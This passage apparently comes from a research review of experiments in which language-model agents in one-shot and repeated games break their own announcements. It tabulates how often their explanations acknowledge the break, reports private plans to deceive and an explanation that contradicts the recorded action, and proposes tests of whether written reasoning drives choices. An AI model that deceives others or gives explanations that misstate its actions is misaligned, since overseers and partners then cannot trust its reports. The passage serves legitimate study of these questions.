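Two studies seem to disagree about whether agents know they are breaking their promises. In the repeated games, agents had already planned the break in private for about four fifths of the broken announcements. In the earlier one-shot games, Shi and colleagues found that models often broke an announcement without mentioning it.

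For the one-shot games, GPT-5.1 scored each of 20,428 explanations that accompanied broken announcements from 1 to 5. The shares below combine all nine models.

| Score | What the explanation contains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
| 2 | The announcement, but no recognition of departing from it | 4.3% |
| 3 | Recognition in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
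| 4 | Explicit terms, such as "lie" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| 5 | Privacy, the chance that others will also deviate, or game theory | 11.5% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking happens without stated awareness. The share of explanations that show awareness is 46 per cent if a score of 3 (neutral recognition) counts as awareness, and 16 per cent if it doesn't.

The scores also varied widely between models. Explanations scored 3 or higher in 79 per cent of cases for Qwen3-235B and 71 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in only 15 per cent for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's choices showed no sign that the announcements affected them, so it may have left the announcements out of its explanations because it ignored them.

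Other explanations match the recorded action less well. In one printed example, Qwen3-30B had announced that it would catch no fish and argues that this is the best choice, but the recorded action is to catch five. Either the model's explanation contradicted its choice, or the record paired the explanation with the wrong answer. Such an explanation would mislead anyone trying to predict the action from it.

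The two studies differ mainly in what they asked agents to write. In the one-shot games, where the announcements were not the agents' own, the prompt asked only for an action and "brief reasoning", so an agent had little reason to mention the announcements. In the repeated games, Shi and colleagues asked separately for the planned action and the planned announcement, so an agent that intended to mislead the others had to describe the difference between the two to answer.

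The studies also count different things. An agent could plan to announce the cheap dish but order the expensive one, and later explain that it ordered the expensive dish because it has a higher payoff. Under the method used for the repeated games, this lie counts as planned. On the awareness scale, the explanation would score 1 because it does not mention the announcement.

Private plans in the repeated games predicted actions fairly well. When an agent's announcement differed from its private plan, it broke the announcement about 90 per cent of the time, averaged over the 18 combinations of model and game. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke its announcement in only about 7 per cent of such cases, as the other players' announcements often gave it a reason to change course.

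A plan could also have caused the action that followed, because the program showed each agent its own plan again before the final choice. Chupilkin's first-period explanations, by contrast, came too late to affect the first move. Showing agents their plans may also have strengthened the link the experiment was measuring, since an agent that is shown its own plan to deceive may be more likely to carry it out. Shi and colleagues call the planning "self-reported" and do not claim that it reveals the model's underlying computation.

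### Changing the reasons to see if the action changes

To test whether a written reason causes an action, an experimenter has to change the reason and keep everything else the same. In the repeated games, the program could show some agents an altered plan before the final choice, with "cheap" in place of "expensive". If those agents then ordered the cheap dish more often than the others, the plan would be at least part of the cause.

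The same approach would work in Chupilkin's game. Agents would write their reasoning before choosing, and the experimenter would replace an argument about the danger of attack with an equally long argument about the value of lasting peace. Some agents should receive an irrelevant passage instead, since extra text can change a model's choice whatever its content. If agents given the argument for peace attacked less often than those given the irrelevant passage, the content of the reasoning would be affecting their choices. Repeating the test with and without a message channel would show whether the channel works by changing the reasons agents consider.

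Even then, the test would cover only the reasoning that a model writes down. Researchers may not see all of that either, because, as Shi and colleagues note, some providers, including OpenAI, filter their models' reasoning before releasing it.
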